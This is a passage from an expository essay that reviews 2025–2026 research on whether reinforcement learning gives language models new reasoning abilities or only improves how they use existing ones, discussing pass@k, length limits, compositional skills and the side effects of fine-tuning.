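Reinforcement learning raised all seven scores, including science by 15.1 points and coding by 10.9. Huan and colleagues conclude that the benefits of reinforcement learning generalise well. They also examined more than 20 released reasoning models and found that, for most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains did not transfer to other areas, though models trained by reinforcement learning did better.

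The planning score rose the most, but it is the least convincing evidence of transfer. The copy trained to imitate solutions without long reasoning gained 3 points on AIME and 58.6 on planning, a larger planning gain than the copy trained by reinforcement learning made. So whatever raised the AIME scores can't explain the planning gain. Perhaps the original model often failed to answer in a form the scoring software could read, and any of the three kinds of training corrected this.

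Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, separates two causes of a higher score that such comparisons mix together. Reasoning models write long solutions, and a solution that runs past the limit on its length counts as wrong. The score is therefore

score = share of solutions finished × share of finished solutions that are right

If a model finishes 60% of its solutions and gets half of those right, it scores 30%. If training only teaches it to write more briefly, so that it finishes 90%, it scores 45% without becoming more accurate on the solutions it finishes.

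Yang compared 20 models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from, which already reasoned at length. All 20 had trained on competition mathematics, most with little or no physics. Under tight limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, changes in how often a model finished accounted for 82% of the changes in score. Sixteen of the models had started from versions that nearly always finished within the limit used in training. In all sixteen, the finished physics solutions became more accurate, which added 3.2 points to the physics score on average. This effect is modest, but it is better evidence of transfer than the jump in planning because neither length nor practice in physics easily explains it.

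A general improvement in reasoning should also help a model combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had learned two mathematical skills by reinforcement learning usually failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that training on the separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks. Scores could therefore rise a lot on a test of isolated skills and hardly at all on a test of combined skills. This would be hard to explain on the one-factor model unless the combined test had a low loading on the factor, which seems unlikely for a test of reasoning.

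### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

Even gains on many tests don't settle whether the training gave the model a new ability or made an existing one easier to use. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that it mostly does the second. They let models attempt each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

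pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will probably fail on a single attempt but has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 128.

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version in 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the original model's successful solutions to 25 very hard GSM8K problems and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them. They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, could add new patterns of reasoning.

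Other studies support this view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved each one at least once in 64 attempts. Yang found that problems the original models had failed in all eight attempts accounted for at most 2.1 points of the trained models' advantage. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved and confirmed just 3.5% of these apparent discoveries.

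Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, gave original and fine-tuned models the same brief training before testing them. Each model trained on one question with its answer, then on the benchmark's other questions without their answers, with a reward for agreeing with its own most common answer. Before this training, the fine-tuned versions of one 7-billion-parameter model outscored it by 27 points on average. Afterward, the lead almost disappeared. A distilled model kept an advantage. Wang and Heckel take this to mean that much of the reported progress was familiarity with the task. But the training they added was itself reinforcement learning, so if reinforcement learning creates reasoning ability, the original model could have gained that ability during the added training.

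*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends the opposite view, that reinforcement learning creates new capabilities by improving simple steps until the model can link them into solutions it could not produce before. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of solving the problem is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, and even with 128 attempts it will probably fail. If training makes each step 90% reliable, the chance on a single attempt rises to 35%, even though the model has learned no new kind of step.

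Whether a model can learn to link steps in this way may depend on its earlier training. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended the chains of problems a model could handle from two parts to between three and five. It didn't help a model that had learned the separate skills but had never seen them combined. The paper notes that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning could teach models to combine skills they already had.

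Longer training can also give different results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* attributes the effect of short training mainly to formatting, but accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% when training continued for another 2,000 steps. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), suggests that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what a model can already do, but may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability. This seems the most reasonable reading so far. Most of the evidence comes from models that are small by the standards of late 2026, so any limit on what reinforcement learning can add may apply only to those models and training runs.

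### Acquiring an ability or expressing it

Part of this disagreement is about what it means to have an ability. A beginner at darts might hit the bullseye once in 64 throws and, after a year of practice, half the time. Hitting it was physically possible from the start, but most people would say that the player has acquired a skill. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, which requires reliable success, a model that solves a problem once in 64 attempts can't yet solve it under those conditions. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) likewise treats success within many attempts as only a rough measure of what a base model's reasoning can support.

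The pattern of gains can't settle the matter either. Suppose each score depends on an ability η and on the fraction u of it that the model puts to use. Leaving out error,

xⱼ = λⱼuη

Every score doubles if training raises u from 0.4 to 0.8, but also if u stays the same and η doubles. In both cases the gains are proportional to the loadings, so the test that detects narrow training can't distinguish gaining an ability from expressing more of an existing one. Unlearning raises the same problem in reverse, since a model can stop giving answers that it still knows.

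Researchers can learn more by helping the original model use the ability it already has, without training it. Yang selected problems on which reinforcement learning had helped under a limit of about 4,000 tokens, where the original models scored 44% and the trained models 68%. With about 64,000 tokens, the original models scored 80%, so most of the advantage on these problems came from finishing within the limit. If the original model still scored lower with ample tokens and good prompts, a change in ability from training would be more plausible.

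On the causal account, what the training changed may matter more than whether the ability is new. If training made each step of the model's reasoning more reliable, the attribute could really have increased, even if the model had occasionally taken all of those steps before. If the model only learned to stop sooner, the rise in its benchmark score has little to do with reasoning.

### Why training changes many attributes at once

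In ablation, researchers choose which component to alter, but in fine-tuning they choose the examples and the reward, and the training procedure changes whichever weights help increase the reward. The model also uses those weights to process every other text it receives. Rewarding correct answers reinforces anything that produces more of them, including clearer formatting, a better length and more careful arithmetic. Fine-tuning is therefore nearly always a fat-handed intervention on reasoning.

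The side effects of fine-tuning can be larger than the intended effect. In Huan's experiment, training a model to imitate long solutions lowered its score for following instructions by 26.9 points and reduced its score on HaluEval, a test of recognising made-up information, from 35.7% to 2.3%. Reinforcement learning did much less damage, but it isn't a selective intervention either. In a small training run by Yang, it halved the number of words such as "wait" and "actually" in each solution, while accuracy stayed the same for solutions that were finished both before and after training.

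To separate some of these effects, researchers could train a second copy of the model on the same problems, in the same format and for the same time, but reward it without regard to whether its answers were right. Yang cites work in which such rewards reproduced much of the usual gain. If the copy rewarded for right answers gained more, and its extra gain was larger on tests with higher loadings even when the tests differed in format, improved reasoning would be a much better explanation than practice with the task. However, this comparison could underestimate the improvement in reasoning, because even rewards unrelated to correctness can strengthen ways of reasoning that the model already tends to use.
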